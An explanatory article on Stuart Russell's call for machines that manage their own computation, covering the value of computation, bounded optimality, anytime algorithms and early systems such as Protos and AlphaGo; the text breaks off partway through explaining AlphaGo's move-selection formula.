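# Deciding what to think about and when to stop: Stuart Russell's missing breakthrough and the reasoning models of 2024–2026

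## What did Stuart Russell say was missing?

Metareasoning is reasoning about one's own reasoning. It involves deciding which computations to do and when to stop and act. People do it whenever they drop an unpromising idea or decide that they have thought long enough about a purchase. The problem is more acute for computers, because there are usually far more calculations that could bear on a decision than a machine has time to do. In 2019 the computer scientist Stuart Russell listed managing "mental activity" among a handful of conceptual breakthroughs that AI still needed to match human abilities. From 2024, language models that reason at length before answering became the leading AI systems. Whether they supplied the missing breakthrough depends on exactly what Russell asked for.

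Russell is a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI. He wrote the field's standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, with Peter Norvig. He also wrote a monograph on limited rationality, *Do the Right Thing* (1991), with Eric Wefald, so the control of computation is his speciality. The public knows him better for his warnings about machines escaping human control. The Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* (2026) covers one of these warnings, about AI agents.

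### The list and its purpose

The list appears in the third chapter of *Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* (2019), a book for general readers about how people could keep control of machines more capable than they are. People often asked Russell when such machines would arrive. On pages 76 and 77 he explains that he usually refused to answer because earlier predictions had failed, no clear threshold marks the arrival, and the remaining obstacles are conceptual, so nobody can predict when they will be overcome. Instead of giving a date, he described those obstacles.

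On page 78, Russell argues that money, data and bigger computers would not remove these obstacles. Faster machines, in his words, "just give you the wrong answer more quickly". He imagines the leading AI experts working as a single team, with unlimited resources, to combine the best ideas of the time into one system. He expects that system to break in the real world, because it would not understand what was going on and could not predict the consequences of its actions. By working out how it would break, researchers can identify the ideas they lack.

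In this list, Russell therefore claimed both that the methods of 2019 lacked certain abilities and that scale alone would not produce them. The two claims can be checked separately. He repeated the second in *If We Succeed* (2022), an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, where he called it "overly optimistic" to suppose that more data or computing power would be enough.

Along with the management of mental activity, Russell's list contains language understanding together with common sense, cumulative learning of concepts and theories, and the discovery of high-level actions. He ranked the last of these highest, calling it "the most important step needed to reach human-level AI" (p. 90). A high-level action, in his sense, is something like buying a plane ticket, which a planner can treat as one step even though it may involve millions of small movements. With a good stock of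 such actions, a plan that reaches far into the future needs only about a dozen steps. Russell thought machines still lacked a method for discovering these actions themselves.

### "Managing mental activity"

The passage, on pages 90–92, begins with people. Russell writes that people learn to think, just as they learn to walk or play the piano. They can also choose, to some extent, what to think about, which he demonstrates by inviting the reader to think about a hamburger or Bulgarian customs regulations. He considers mental activity in some ways more complex than activity in the outside world, because a brain has far more moving parts than a body and those parts move much faster.

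His example from computing is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo chooses a move by building a search tree from the current board position. Each branch is a possible move, and further branches lead from it to the possible replies. One unit of computation adds a branch and evaluates the position at its end. The program performs millions or billions of these units for every move it plays, and each time it has to choose which part of the tree to extend.

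The selection matters because the full tree is too large to search. In a December 2018 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Russell put the number of possible continuations over 40 to 60 moves at about 10²⁰⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the universe. AlphaGo favours moves that look promising or whose worth is still uncertain. According to the book, it very approximately chooses the computations expected to improve its eventual decision. Theorists define the value of computation as that expected improvement minus a penalty for the computing used.

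Russell says AlphaGo's designers could work out a reasonable scheme of this kind because the program's computation is simple and every unit of it is of the same kind. The only decision is where in the tree to put the next unit. He thinks AlphaGo is probably quite efficient among programs that use this basic unit, but probably extremely inefficient compared with other kinds of programs.

Russell cites Lee Sedol as evidence that computation can be organized differently. He estimates that Lee probably performed no more than a few thousand units of computation per move, but of many kinds. A human player divides the board into subgames and tries to resolve their interactions. The player also recognizes possible goals, makes plans with actions such as keeping a group of stones alive, thinks about how to achieve a specific goal, and rules out whole classes of moves because they fail to address a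 serious threat.

The figure for Lee is a guess, and nobody can count a person's thoughts in the units of a search program. A single judgement that rules out a class of moves may replace a very large number of tree extensions. This does little to weaken the argument, which is that one thought of the right kind can replace an enormous amount of uniform search.

The history of Go itself, which Russell recounted on the Lex Fridman Podcast, is more awkward for him. Before AlphaGo, he and others had thought that a program would have to play Go roughly as people do, by treating the board as perhaps five to ten weakly connected parts, analysing each, and then revising the analyses where the parts interact. Everyday life has a similar structure. Someone typing a paper doesn't yet have to decide whether to fetch the milk or the butter first, but does have to finish before the shops close. Solving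 Go this way would have brought progress on problems outside games, but AlphaGo won without it. Russell found the program "a little bit disappointing" for that reason, since its design did not differ much from that of the chess program Deep Blue, or even from Arthur Samuel's checkers program of the 1950s. Its strength came from evaluating positions extremely well and from following some lines deeply while abandoning others early.

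After the comparison with Lee, Russell wrote in the book, "We simply don't know how to organize such complex and varied computational activity". He said researchers did not know how to integrate the results of different kinds of thinking and build on them, or how to allocate computing resources among those kinds to reach good decisions as quickly as possible.

On page 92 he adds that an architecture as simple as AlphaGo's "cannot possibly work in the real world". Decisions there routinely involve billions of primitive steps, compared with tens for a Go program. The number of possible actions at any point is almost infinite, so an agent cannot think about them all. Unlike a Go program, the agent also isn't given a problem to solve.

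The word "possibly" deserves some caution, because a simple design had already succeeded at Go, where Russell had expected to need a more complex one. Still, the differences he describes between a board game and the world remain real after AlphaGo's victory. His argument leaves open whether "simple" refers to a machine's basic operation or to everything the machine can build out of it. AlphaGo is simple in both senses, so it can't settle which one applies.

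Russell says that a system with the last two advances on his list, the ability to discover high-level actions and to direct its computation towards quick, significant improvements in its decisions, would be a formidable decision maker. It would have much of the efficiency of human thought without people's tiny short-term memory and slow hardware. He then asks what would still be missing if researchers combined everything they knew with all four advances on the list, one of which is the management of thinking. He answers on pages 92 and 93 that nothing else of great significance is obviously missing for systems that achieve their objectives effectively, although the only way to be sure is to build one.

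He put this more briefly in *Access to Much Greater Intelligence Will Be a Step-Change in Our Civilization*, a getAbstract interview about the book. He called for systems capable of "managing and directing their own computational activities", so that "what they think about is useful for what they need to do". This wording covers only relevance, leaving out speed and also the variety of computations that takes up much of the discussion of Lee Sedol. As in the book, he put another item first, which he described here as reasoning and planning over long time scales.

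Later versions of the list omit the management of thinking. In *The Future of AI*, his slides for a Berkeley course in spring 2021, Russell listed four things as still missing: real understanding of language, the integration of learning with knowledge, long-range thinking at multiple levels of abstraction, and the cumulative discovery of concepts and theories. His 2022 essay mentions language, decisions over long timescales, and the cumulative use of knowledge. Slides are terse and the essay presents its items only as examples, so neither omission is a retraction, but they suggest he found this item the easiest to leave out when space was short.

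### Four requirements

The passage in *Human Compatible* can be divided into four requirements for judging later systems. This division is an interpretation, and Russell gives no such list.

| Requirement | Basis in the book | AlphaGo, on Russell's account |
|---|---|---|
| Control of thinking should be learned | People learn how to think (pp. 90–91) | Designers worked out the scheme |
| A system should spend effort in proportion to its value | Good decisions should come as quickly as possible (pp. 91–92) | Approximately met |
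| A system should choose what to think about | An agent cannot afford to consider everything it might do (p. 92) | Met only within the search tree of one game |
| A system should combine different kinds of thinking | Lee Sedol's varied computations, and the need to integrate their results (p. 91) | Not met, since every unit is of one kind |

The support for these requirements is uneven. Russell is explicit about the need to combine different kinds of thinking, and his complaint about the state of the art is mainly about that. The requirement of learning rests on a remark about people, which doesn't strictly imply anything about machines, because a designer who knew the right scheme could build it in. It is worth including because, by Russell's account, nobody knew the right scheme for complex and varied thinking.

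Spending effort in proportion to its value and choosing what to think about are nearly the same thing inside AlphaGo, because one rule for extending the search tree determines both. They differ once a system has more than one problem to work on, because a machine could give a question exactly as much thought as it warrants and still have picked a question that did not matter.

### The basic terms

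Reasoning models, the systems that became prominent from 2024, work on quite different principles from AlphaGo, and describing them takes a few terms.

A language model is an AI model trained on large amounts of text so that it can perform tasks such as translating, summarizing or answering questions. It is a neural network, a web of simple connected units, and training adjusts the strength of the connections until the network predicts well how a text continues. To produce text, the model computes the next small piece from everything that precedes it, adds that piece to the end, and repeats. *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (2026) describes this as a sequence of functions F₁, F₂ and so on, where Fᵢ takes a string of i pieces and returns the next one.

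These pieces are called tokens. A token is a word or part of a word from the model's fixed vocabulary, and a long word such as "metareasoning" may take several. Because the model runs its network again for each token it writes, the number of tokens roughly measures how much computing it has used on an answer. A token is somewhat like a new branch in AlphaGo's search, since each is the basic step that the system repeats to produce its result. But unlike a branch, which can only represent a move in Go, a series of tokens can state a goal, split a problem into parts or check an earlier result.

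A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. Since each token becomes part of the input for the next, the model can use what it has already written, much as a person uses notes on paper. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *International AI Safety Report 2026* with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives high up until someone grinds it, and stays dry until it drowns. A model without a chain of thought answered "sugar cube" and then gave a forced reading of each line to match. A reasoning model first restated each clue, considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settled on the correct answer, a coffee bean.

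Just before choosing the coffee bean, the model wrote that the pencil and the candle seemed to fit well. Oddities like this are a reason not to read a chain of thought as a transcript of what happens inside the network. *State over Tokens* (2025) distinguishes the reasoning tokens, which improve the answer as part of the model's input, from the reasoning text, which is the same tokens as a human reader understands them. The text is not a faithful explanation of how the model arrived at its answer. A study of how a model manages its thinking should therefore examine how it behaves with more or fewer tokens, as well as what it writes about its own progress.

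Reinforcement learning is a training method that rewards a model for desirable outputs and penalizes it for undesirable ones. Russell gives the example on page 89 of training a robot to stand up by rewarding it for getting its head farther from the ground. The engineers don't have to specify the movements, but they do have to know what standing up is to define the reward. For language models, the reward can come from people's judgements of which outputs they prefer. In mathematics and programming, it can come from objectively checkable criteria, such as whether the answer is right. Bengio and colleagues describe this variant as a way to improve performance where factual correctness matters. A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained by reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before it answers.

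Test-time compute is the computation a model uses to answer a question, as opposed to the computation its developers used to train it. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026) describes two basic ways to use more of it. A model can work in sequence, by writing a longer chain of reasoning, or in parallel, by producing several attempts from which it or another program selects the best. With enough test-time compute, a model with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) can outperform one with 405 billion on mathematical benchmarks.

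The extra computation costs money and keeps the user waiting, and whether it is worthwhile depends on the task. *Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats such reasoning as a problem of getting the best score within a limited budget. This is close to the allocation problem Russell described in 2019, except that a person or a surrounding program may set the budget, whereas Russell wanted the machine to manage its own.

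## How can an agent choose its own computations rationally?

A theory of how to choose computations, which Russell had helped to develop, was already about thirty years old when he wrote in 2019 that nobody knew how to organize complex and varied thinking. The theory treats a computation as a trade in which an agent gives up time or computing power for a chance of making a better decision. An agent is anything that perceives and acts, such as a person, a robot or a chess program.

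### Counting the cost of thinking

In classical decision theory, a rational agent takes the action with the highest expected utility. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is, and an action's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The theory doesn't account for the time or computation needed to work out which action is best, so a chess player who followed it exactly would have to find the best move instantly.

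Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, objected that real people and firms have limited time and powers of deliberation, and called for the study of bounded rationality. Much of his work concerned satisficing, which means searching only until some option meets a preset standard. Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, gives the example of someone booking a hotel room for a conference. The person wants a three-star room with breakfast, within five miles and for less than $150, and takes the first one that qualifies. This saves effort, but the person may reject an excellent $100 room six miles away and then book a barely adequate one.

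The statistician I. J. Good distinguished ordinary, or "type I", rationality from "type II" rationality, which he defined as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". In 1968 he proposed using the idea to control search in chess. That same year, the decision analyst Matheson arrived at a similar idea from the theory of information value, which estimates what a piece of information is worth before anyone buys it. Running a computation is like buying information, although the result already follows from what the agent knows.

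Eric Horvitz, then at Stanford University, applied this thinking to medical decision systems in *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints* (1987). The time needed for exact reasoning with probabilities can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, and a patient in intensive care cannot wait that long. A rough method that finishes soon may therefore have a higher expected value than an exact one. Horvitz defined the net value of computation as the improvement in the decision minus the disadvantages of the extra inference. These could include both delay and a doctor's inability to understand the reasons for the machine's advice.

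### The value of a computation

Russell and Wefald, working from the late 1980s, applied the same accounting to individual steps of reasoning. The value of a computation is the expected value of the best action after the computation, minus the value of the action now preferred, minus the cost of the computation:

value of C = E[value of the best action after C] − value of the action now preferred − cost of C

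E is the average over the results the computation might produce. Before the cost is subtracted, the difference cannot be negative for an agent with consistent beliefs, because the agent can always keep its original choice.

Suppose an agent must choose between option A, which is worth 10, and option B, which is equally likely to be worth 4 or 14. B's expected value is 9, so the agent currently prefers A. A computation would reveal what B is worth. If B is worth 14, the agent switches to it. If B is worth 4, the agent stays with A and gets 10. The average result is 12, so the computation improves the expected result by 2. If the computation uses resources worth 1, its net value is 1 and it is worth doing. If it uses resources worth 3, its net value is −1, and the agent should take A without doing the computation.

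Now suppose that B is worth either 8 or 10. Its expected value is still 9, and the agent is still uncertain about it, but finding out B's true value is worthless because B can't turn out to be better than A. The value of a computation therefore comes entirely from its chance of changing what the agent does.

Russell turned the definition into a rule with two steps in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (2013), a paper that dates from 1990. The agent keeps performing the computation with the highest net value until none has a positive value, and then it takes the action that looks best. For a computation about an alternative to the current favourite, he wrote the expected benefit as

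∫ (x − α) p(x) dx, taken over all x above α

where α is the value of the favourite and p(x) is the probability density of the alternative's value after the computation. Only results above α count, each in proportion to how far it exceeds α. In the example, B exceeds A by 4 with a probability of one half, which gives the benefit of 2. A computation about the favourite itself works the other way round, since it helps when it shows the favourite to be worse than the next best option.

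The same reasoning lets a program skip parts of a problem. Russell called a position in a game tree irrelevant if no change in its value could change which move looks best. A search program can often determine this from the values of neighbouring positions, without calculating any probabilities. It can then discard the position and everything below it.

An agent can more easily weigh the benefits of thinking if it assumes that the value lost by delaying action depends only on how long it thinks, whatever action it finally chooses. Liu's *Rational Metareasoning* (1999), a summary of a chapter of Russell and Wefald's book, sets out this simplification. It is reasonable in many games but often false in medicine. In one case in his 1990 thesis, *Computation and Action Under Bounded Resources*, Horvitz modelled a patient who might have either heart failure or a low volume of blood. The constant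 for how fast delay reduced the benefit of treatment was ten times larger for heart failure than for low blood volume.

The other assumption is that, before performing a computation, the agent can forecast how it will change the agent's estimates. Russell got such forecasts for the board game Othello from statistics on how the values of positions vary. The equivalent statistics are much harder to specify for the varied thoughts he later attributed to Lee Sedol, such as considering how to keep a group of stones alive. The rule applies to any kind of computation, so an agent could in principle use it to choose between kinds of thinking, but it would need a forecast for each kind.

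### Why looking one step ahead fails

The examples so far involve only one computation, but real thinking takes many, and some are useful only in combination. Suppose A is worth 12 and B is the sum of two unknown amounts, x and y. Each amount is 2 or 7 with equal chance, so B's expected value is 9. The agent can look up x, y or both, and each look-up reduces its payoff by 0.1.

If the agent looks up x alone and finds that it is 7, its estimate of B rises to 11.5, which is still less than 12. If x is 2, the estimate falls to 6.5. Either way the agent stays with A, so by the calculation in the previous examples, looking up x has no benefit and a value of −0.1. The same is true of y. An agent that judges each computation as though it had to act immediately afterwards will therefore take A without looking up x or y.

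A better plan is to look up x, then look up y only if x is 7. In that case B is worth 14 or 9, depending on y, and the agent gets 14 or 12, an average of 13, so looking up y gains 1. But x is 7 only half the time, so the plan gains 0.5 on average. The agent always pays for one look and half the time for a second, at an average cost of 0.15, so the plan nets 0.35. Always looking up both would net only 0.3, because half the time the agent would pay to learn y when it no longer mattered.

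The single-step assumption is attractive because the agent doesn't have to consider sequences of computations, which soon become too numerous to list. Russell and Wefald (1989) themselves showed in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* that the assumption is "untenable in general", although their Othello program still did well with it.

### Thinking as a decision problem of its own

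The remedy in principle is to treat the choice of what to compute next as a decision problem in its own right, the meta-level decision problem. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Selecting Computations*, express it as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of a series of choices with uncertain results. It has four parts:

- A state is the list of results that the agent's computations have produced so far.
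- In each state, the agent can perform any of the computations available to it or stop.
- If it computes, the result arrives with the probability that the earlier results imply, and the agent moves to a new state.
- Each computation brings a reward of −c, where c is its cost. Stopping brings a reward equal to the expected value of the action that then looks best.

An agent should maximize its expected total reward, E[(value of the chosen action) − cN], where N is the number of computations it performs. We can solve a small problem by working backwards from the states in which little remains to learn. For the example with x and y, this gives the following values.

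| What the agent knows | Estimate of B | Value of stopping | Value of another look, then the best continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| x is 7 | 11.5 | 12 | 12.9 |
| x is 2 | 6.5 | 12 | 11.9 |
| Nothing yet | 9 | 12 | 12.35 |

The last row depends on the two above it. After one look, the agent is equally likely to be in a position worth 12.9 or in one worth 12, where it stops. The average is 12.45, or 12.35 after subtracting the cost of the look. *Learning to select computations* (2017) defines the value of a computation as the improvement from performing it and then continuing optimally, minus the cost of the whole sequence of computations. By this definition, the first look is worth 0.35 and stopping is always worth 0.

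Hay and colleagues proved that in such problems, an agent following the one-step rule can stop too early but never too late, because whenever it would compute again, an agent following the best policy would too. They also found that stopping under the one-step rule is safe if the rule would also have the agent stop in every state it could reach by thinking further. The example doesn't meet this condition, because under the rule the agent would look at y after finding that x is 7.

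They also proved that an optimal agent's expected number of computations cannot exceed the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. In the example, perfect information is worth 0.5 and each look costs 0.1, so the agent should make no more than five looks on average. It actually makes 1.5.

This limit applies to the average number of computations, and a particular case can take many more. Hay and colleagues describe a choice between an action that succeeds half the time and one that succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time. The agent can run simulations of the uncertain action. If one simulation fails and the next succeeds, the two results cancel out, and the agent has as much reason to continue as it did before them. It will stop eventually, but by then it may have used more computation than the decision was worth. Each simulation was still rational,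 because the agent could not recover the computation it had already used.

The value of a computation also depends on the other options available. In another of their examples, P is worth −1.5 or 1.5, Q is worth 0.25 or 1.75, and R has a known value. Learning the value of either P or Q reduces the agent's utility by 0.2. The agent should examine P first if R is worth 0, but Q first if R is worth 1. P and Q are the same in both cases, so no fixed score for each could always produce the right order.

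The meta-level problem differs from the bandit problem, in which a gambler chooses which of several slot machines to play next. Bandit rules guide the search in many Go programs. But every play of a slot machine wins or loses real money, whereas simulating a terrible move takes no more computation than simulating a good one. Hay and colleagues note that bandit rules therefore avoid unpromising actions too much, and that they don't specify when to stop and act.

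### Anytime algorithms

Deciding when to stop is easier if stopping early still leaves the agent with a useful answer. An anytime algorithm is one that an agent can interrupt at any moment and that gives better answers the longer it runs. Horvitz called such procedures flexible. In his thesis he asked that their answers improve with more computation, improve without large jumps, and eventually reach the best one.

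He used sorting to illustrate this. The fastest standard methods give nothing useful until they finish. Other methods take longer but produce usable results on the way. Shellsort steadily brings all the records closer to their final positions, while selection sort completes the list from one end. A librarian who needs the worst late borrowers in exact order might prefer selection sort, so the value of an unfinished answer depends on what someone wants it for. If there is certainly enough time to finish, the faster all-or-nothing method is better.

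When the agent knows how quickly an answer improves, it can calculate the ideal time to stop. Suppose the quality of an answer after r seconds is 1 − e^(−kr), so that it rises quickly at first and then levels off towards 1, and suppose each second of delay costs C. The agent should continue as long as another second adds more quality than it costs. Horvitz shows that the two are equal at

r* = ln(k/C) / k

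With k at 0.1 and C at 0.04, the ideal thinking time is 9.16 seconds. The answer then has a quality of 0.6, and the delay subtracts 0.37, leaving a net value of 0.23. If C doubles, the ideal time falls to 2.23 seconds and the net value to 0.02. If C is 0.1 or more per second, the agent should not think at all. A fixed amount of thinking that suits one situation can therefore be badly wrong in another that differs only in urgency.

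Such a smooth curve is an idealization. Horvitz expected that an agent would usually be uncertain how much its answer would improve with more computation, so it would need a probability distribution over possible results instead of a formula. He also considered uncertain deadlines, for which anytime algorithms are especially useful because an all-or-nothing method gives no answer if the deadline arrives before it finishes.

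### Why exact solutions are out of reach

Solving the meta-level problem exactly is often harder than solving the agent's original problem. In *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* (2003), Conitzer and Sandholm proved that it is computationally hard to solve exactly three basic tasks that most metareasoning systems would face.

Their first case concerns a newspaper company with delivery trucks in three cities. It receives its orders at midnight and needs routes by 5 a.m. An anytime algorithm can improve the routes in any city, and the company knows exactly how much it would save in each city for any amount of computing time. The best plan for five hours is to spend three on one city and two on another, which saves 2.5. With six hours, the best plan is to spend all six on the remaining city, which saves 4. Because the extra hour changes the whole plan, the company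 cannot find the best allocation by extending a good shorter one.

Conitzer and Sandholm proved that this task is NP-complete. No known method solves every case of such a problem in time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size. The difficulty disappears if the returns from computing always diminish, because the company can then give each minute to whichever city currently benefits most. Conitzer and Sandholm point out that returns often don't behave this way. Many algorithms have a setup phase with no improvement, and some improve again after a plateau when they switch methods.

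Uncertainty adds further difficulty because the best choice of what to investigate next can depend on earlier results. Conitzer and Sandholm imagine a robot that can dig for gold, silver or copper at three sites but doesn't have time to test them all. Its best plan is to test for silver first. If it finds silver, it should use the remaining time to test for gold, because only finding gold could change its decision about where to dig. If there is no silver, it should test for copper, which is worth less than gold but much more likely to be there. Even when each option allows only one test with two possible results, finding the best first test is at least as hard as the NP-complete problems. Their third case, in which the agent chooses tests to find out the state of the world, belongs in general to a class of problems that experts believe is harder still.

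These results concern worst cases and exact solutions, and they depend on how the problem is framed. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) shows that if an agent's planning algorithm is fixed and runs in polynomial time, the agent can also solve the metareasoning problem in polynomial time, although that problem is as hard as any problem solvable in polynomial time. Supervising one known planner is therefore feasible in theory, but allocating effort freely among many problems and methods, which is much closer to what Russell wanted, generally is not.

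### The regress of reasoning about reasoning

Choosing a computation is itself a computation. If an agent should think about how long to think, it seems that it should also think about how long to spend on that decision, and so on without end.

Thorstad illustrates the regress with a person deciding how much to save for retirement this year. The basic problem is which sum to choose. A larger problem includes choosing a procedure for deciding on the sum, and a still larger one includes choosing how to select that procedure. Each new level appears to improve on the one below for the same reason. It becomes unclear which problem the person really faces, and whether any choice counts as rational.

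Some theorists have responded by showing mathematically that, under certain conditions, the series of problems approaches a limit that has a best option, or that from some level onwards further reflection always leads to the same action. Thorstad is sceptical, because people with limited minds don't face an infinite series of problems. The conditions can also be strict. In one result, a solution exists only if the agent's procedure leads to the same action whatever the state of the world, which would make deliberation pointless.

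A more practical reply is that the upper levels can use little computation. Horvitz wrote in his thesis that the regress argument assumes the control problem is at least as complex as the problem being controlled. A designer can make control much simpler, for example by having the controller consider only a few features of the problem and how fast the answer is improving. He expected most of the benefit to come from a single level of such control. The level above is then the designer's standing decision that the controller is useful enough to justify the computation it uses.

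*Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* (2021), which Horvitz wrote with Jack Breese in 1990, examines how much time an agent should give to metareasoning. Time committed to metareasoning is no longer available for carrying out a solution, so there is an ideal division between the two. In the earlier stopping-time example, suppose a machine that always thinks for 9.16 seconds meets a case in which delay reduces the value twice as much as usual. Thinking for 9.16 seconds gives a net value of −0.13, whereas the ideal time for the new case gives 0.02. Working out the new time is therefore an improvement only if it takes less than about 1.9 seconds. If the controller takes a small and constant amount of time, the agent can subtract that amount and doesn't need to reason about it further.

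Another reply is that a designer can analyse a whole class of problems in advance and give the agent simple rules for deciding when to continue. In *Do the right thing*, Furcy (1999) summarizes Russell and Wefald's chapter on the design of such agents and reports that they insisted on the importance of compiling reasoning into rules this way. The rules will suit some cases less well than a fresh analysis would, but applying them takes almost no computation.

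An agent can also learn such a policy from experience. The meta-level problem is a Markov decision process, so reinforcement learning applies to it. The agent tries different ways of thinking and receives a reward for good decisions and a penalty for the computation it uses. Researchers have since tried rewards of this kind on language models. The underlying problem is still hard, but learning moves most of the computation to training, and the agent can use the result in many later decisions. People seem to do something similar when they learn how to think, as Russell described in *Human Compatible*.

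### Bounded optimality

Russell's answer was to change what the theory requires of an agent. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) compares four definitions of rationality, which differ in what an agent has to get right.

| Definition | What it requires | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect rationality | The best action at every moment | Working out the action takes time |
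| Calculative rationality | The action that was best when deliberation began | The answer may come far too late |
| Metalevel rationality | The best combination of computations and action for each decision | Choosing the computations also takes time |
| Bounded optimality | The best program that the machine can run | Someone has to find the program |

A chess program can be calculatively rational and still take 10⁵⁰ times too long to choose its move. Metalevel rationality takes account of that delay but leaves out the effort of choosing the computations, which is how the regress begins. Bounded optimality includes every cost at once, because it judges a complete program by the results of running it. In symbols,

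l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l that machine M can run

where V is the average utility the program achieves on machine M in a set of environments E. If thinking about thinking makes the program too slow, its results will be worse and another program will beat it. There is nothing left over to optimize at a higher level.

Russell and Subramanian illustrate this with chess on a computer that has eight megabytes of memory. A finite number of programs (2 raised to the power 2²⁶) can fit in that memory, and only some of them play legal chess. At least one of these must have the best expected score under tournament rules, so a bounded-optimal program exists, even though no program can play with perfect rationality. Russell and Subramanian do not identify the bounded-optimal program.

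For simpler machines, they could prove which program was best. One example is an automatic mail sorter that has several procedures for reading an address, each with a known quality and running time. If the arrival time of the next letter is known exactly, the sorter should run the single best procedure that finishes before then. If each second of running time reduces the value of the result by a fixed amount, it should run the procedure with the highest quality after that reduction. If the next letter may arrive at any moment, running several procedures in sequence can be better than running just one.

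In one of their examples, three procedures have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and take 2, 5 and 7 seconds, and the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time within 10 seconds. Running only the slowest gives an expected quality of 0.21, because the deadline usually comes before it finishes. Running all three from fastest to slowest gives 0.25, the same as running only the five-second procedure. The sorter does not have to reason about the order while it works, because the designer has already fixed it.

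Bounded optimality gives the designer a coherent target but little guidance on how to reach it for a complicated agent. The definition also leaves out the effort of the designer's search, which could be immense for a general-purpose program. And the best program depends on the environments in E, so one that manages its computation perfectly on the problems it was built for may do badly on others.

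Judging whole programs also changes what counts as a mistake. Thorstad discusses a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people quickly answer that the ball costs ten cents, although the right answer is five. A person could avoid such errors by checking every quick answer, but this would take a lot of effort, most of it spent on answers that were already good enough. A well-designed mind will therefore sometimes give a wrong answer. Similarly, a single case in which a machine stops too early or thinks for too long does not show that it manages its thinking badly. We should judge it by how well it does across many problems, taking into account how much computation it uses.

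A bounded-optimal agent does not have to calculate the value of computation explicitly. Russell and Subramanian judge an agent first by its behaviour, and their definition leaves open how, or whether, it reasons. If a learned habit of stopping at the right moment gives better results on a particular machine than explicit calculation, the best program for that machine will use the habit.

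## How far had this got before 2020?

When *Human Compatible* came out in 2019, some programs explicitly calculated the value of computation, and others had learned from experience when to stop computing. One learned method came within two per cent of the best possible policy on small test problems. But all these programs worked in narrow domains and chose among computations that were nearly all of the same kind.

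### Deciding when to treat a patient

Horvitz's program Protos decided how long to keep calculating before it recommended a medical treatment. It used belief networks, which model how diseases, symptoms and test results affect one another's probabilities. Exact probabilities can take too long to calculate, so Horvitz gave Protos an anytime method that divides the calculation into subproblems and solves the most informative ones first. Each solution narrows the range that must contain the exact probability.

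Protos compared this range with a threshold, the probability at which two treatments would be equally good. The threshold shifted over time because delay reduced the benefit of one treatment faster than the other. The program stopped when the expected gain from narrowing the range no longer exceeded the loss from waiting.

In the earlier case of a patient with either heart failure or low blood volume, an exact answer required solving 108 subproblems. Protos solved one, stopped after nine seconds and recommended treatment for low blood volume. This decision was worth 0.72 on a scale where the best outcome was worth 1. The full calculation would have led to the same treatment after 865 seconds, and the delay would have reduced its value to 0.66.

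Stopping early could also be the better choice even when it led Protos to the wrong treatment. In a second case, Protos stopped after 89 seconds and recommended treating low blood volume, although an instant exact analysis would have favoured treating heart failure. The decision was worth 0.21, compared with 0.18 for finishing the calculation. When Horvitz doubled the rate at which delay harmed a patient with heart failure, Protos computed for longer (113 seconds) because the change also moved the threshold between the treatments.

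These are single cases with illustrative utilities, so they don't measure how much the program would have helped in a hospital. Protos looked only a short way ahead. In the second case, the estimated value of computing fell to zero but became positive again at 120 seconds, which was too far ahead for the program to detect. Protos also controlled only how long a calculation ran. A person had to give it the decision problem and the utilities.

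### Choosing which moves to examine

Russell and Wefald's game-playing programs chose both which position to examine next and when to stop. Russell tested a later version at Othello against alpha-beta search, a standard method that looks a fixed number of moves ahead and skips positions that provably cannot affect the choice. Both programs used the same function to evaluate positions. When alpha-beta looked two moves ahead, each program won eight games, and Russell's examined 9,280 positions while alpha-beta examined 44,866. When alpha-beta looked six moves ahead, Russell's program won six games to two and examined 76,371 positions while alpha-beta examined 4,640,323.

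Eight games are a small sample. The count of positions also excludes the time the program spent choosing them, though that overhead would have to be very large to cancel out a sixtyfold difference. Russell expected the method to be much more effective in complex games such as Go.

Russell and Wefald also wrote DTA*, a program for puzzles and route-finding, which Prasangsit (1999) summarizes. Suppose one first move seems to lead to the shortest route. Further search can change that choice only if every known way of continuing from the move turns out to be longer than the best alternative. DTA* therefore starts with the continuation least likely to turn out longer. If that continuation still looks shorter than the best alternative, the program keeps its choice and needn't examine the others.

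Some years before AlphaGo, Hay and colleagues tried the theory on Go. They modified Pachi, a program that evaluates moves by simulating how the game might continue. Pachi normally used UCT, a rule from the bandit problem, to choose which moves to simulate. The new version estimated an upper limit on the value of simulating each move further. It stopped simulating when no estimate exceeded a set threshold and saved the unused simulations for later moves. On a small 9×9 board, with 10,000 simulations allowed per move, the new version won 64% of its games against the original.

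The new rule applied only to the choice among moves in the current position. Deeper in the tree, where simulations serve to improve the estimate of a position, Hay and colleagues had no better method than UCT. They also had to find the stopping threshold by experiment. *A Stochastic Process Model of Classical Search* (2015) concluded that their theory was not yet a full framework for tree search. It also criticized DTA* for using utility estimates that could not obey the standard axioms of probability and utility.

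### AlphaGo's selection rule

AlphaGo used a simpler rule. At each position s in its search tree, it follows the move a with the highest score:

score = Q(s, a) + c × P(s, a) × √(ΣN(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

Sheppard (2018), in *PUCT formula*, a message to a mailing list for Go programmers, gives the second part in this form, from the paper on AlphaGo's successor AlphaGo Zero. The terms have the following meanings:

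- Q(s, a) is the average result of the simulations that have passed through the move so far.
- P(s, a) is the probability that a neural network gives the move before any search.
- N(s, a) is the number of times the search has already followed the move, and ΣN(s, b) is the total for all moves from that position.
- c is a constant that sets how much the second part counts relative to Q.

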